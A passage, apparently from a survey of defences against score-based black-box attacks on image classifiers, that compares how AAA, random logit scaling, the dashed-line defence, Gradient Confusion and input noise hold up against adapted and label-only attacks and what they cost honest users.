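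Averaging doesn't help against a fixed map, but an attacker can allow for the map's shape. Chen and colleagues tested this on their own defence, AAA. Accuracy fell from 81.4 to 57.3 per cent for the linear version but only from 78.3 to 76.4 per cent for the sine version, so they recommended using the sine version against such attackers. Their test stopped after 100 queries. In *Random Logit Scaling*, which allowed 10,000, an adapted attack raised the success rate against the sine version from 45.8 to 81.4 per cent. It needed 2,946 queries on average, so a 100-query test could not have shown this increase.

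*Dashed Line Defense* reports a similar weakness. Its authors ran the ordinary Square Attack and three adapted versions, and the table gives accuracy under the ordinary attack, then under the most damaging of the four. The last column shows how an undefended network fared against the version that did most damage to the dashed line:

| Network | AAA, sine | Dashed line | No defence, same attack as dashed line's worst |
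|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 52.4% → 36.8% | 72.3% → 60.9% | 58.1% |
| RegNet-Y | 61.7% → 41.5% | 76.4% → 66.3% | 61.5% |
| MaxViT-T | 70.5% → 56.3% | 91.0% → 81.4% | 78.0% |

The dashed line did better than AAA, but its worst-case figures overstate its robustness. The attack used to obtain them is so weak that an undefended WideResNet-50 keeps 58.1 per cent accuracy against it, compared with 1.6 per cent against the ordinary Square Attack. A stronger attack that still handles the jumps could bring the dashed line's accuracy well below 60 per cent.

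Gradient Confusion has been tested even less. Javeri and colleagues tried two adapted attacks against it on ViT-B/16, one meant for random defences and the other for AAA. These attacks succeeded on 24.0 and 30.1 per cent of images, compared with 33.8 per cent for the ordinary attack. Neither was designed for Gradient Confusion, so its resistance to an attacker who knows how it works is still largely untested.

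### Costs to honest users

Everyone who uses the service receives the altered scores. If $m$ varies between 0.5 and 10, the cat photograph, whose unaltered confidence is 0.774, can get a score anywhere from 0.546 to almost 1. A hospital or moderation team that accepts answers above 0.9 without review would accept this answer 89 per cent of the time, and sending the same photograph again could lead to a different decision.

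AAA always gives the same answer to the same image, but it can rank images in the wrong order of confidence. In the linear version, the target displayed margin is 4 for an image with a true margin of 2, and 2 for an image with a true margin of 4. A user who sends the least certain cases to a human reviewer may therefore send the wrong ones, even though the average calibration is good.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, Javeri and colleagues measured how far each defence moved the probabilities, adding up the sizes of the changes over all classes. The average was 0.11 for input noise, 0.28 for AAA, 0.33 for random scaling and 0.58 for Gradient Confusion. An average of 0.58 means that 29 percentage points of probability typically moved from some classes to others. This exceeds Gradient Confusion's own limit of 0.5, presumably because the service rescales the probabilities and restores the label after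 the optimisation. Javeri and colleagues give no calibration error for Gradient Confusion, and *Dashed Line Defense* gives none for its own method.

Input noise can also lower accuracy on unaltered images. At a strength of 0.02, accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9 to 73.0 per cent on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the network on noisy images, which let them raise the noise to 0.05 with 92.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Square Attack's failure rate on that dataset rose from 12 to 38 per cent. Gradient Confusion leaves the label unchanged but makes each answer take about 15 per cent longer.

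### Attackers who ignore the scores

A defence that preserves every label gives a label-only attacker the same answers as an undefended service. Chen and colleagues set such attacks aside as too inefficient to matter. In their test, a label-only attack with 2,500 queries hardly affected an undefended CIFAR-10 network at small Euclidean bounds, but at the largest bound it cut accuracy to 10.4 per cent. Label-only attacks have since come to need fewer queries, so an attacker who fails with altered scores can switch to labels using a moderate number of queries. Input noise is a partial exception, because it sometimes changes the label of an image close to the boundary, where label-only attackers send most of their queries.
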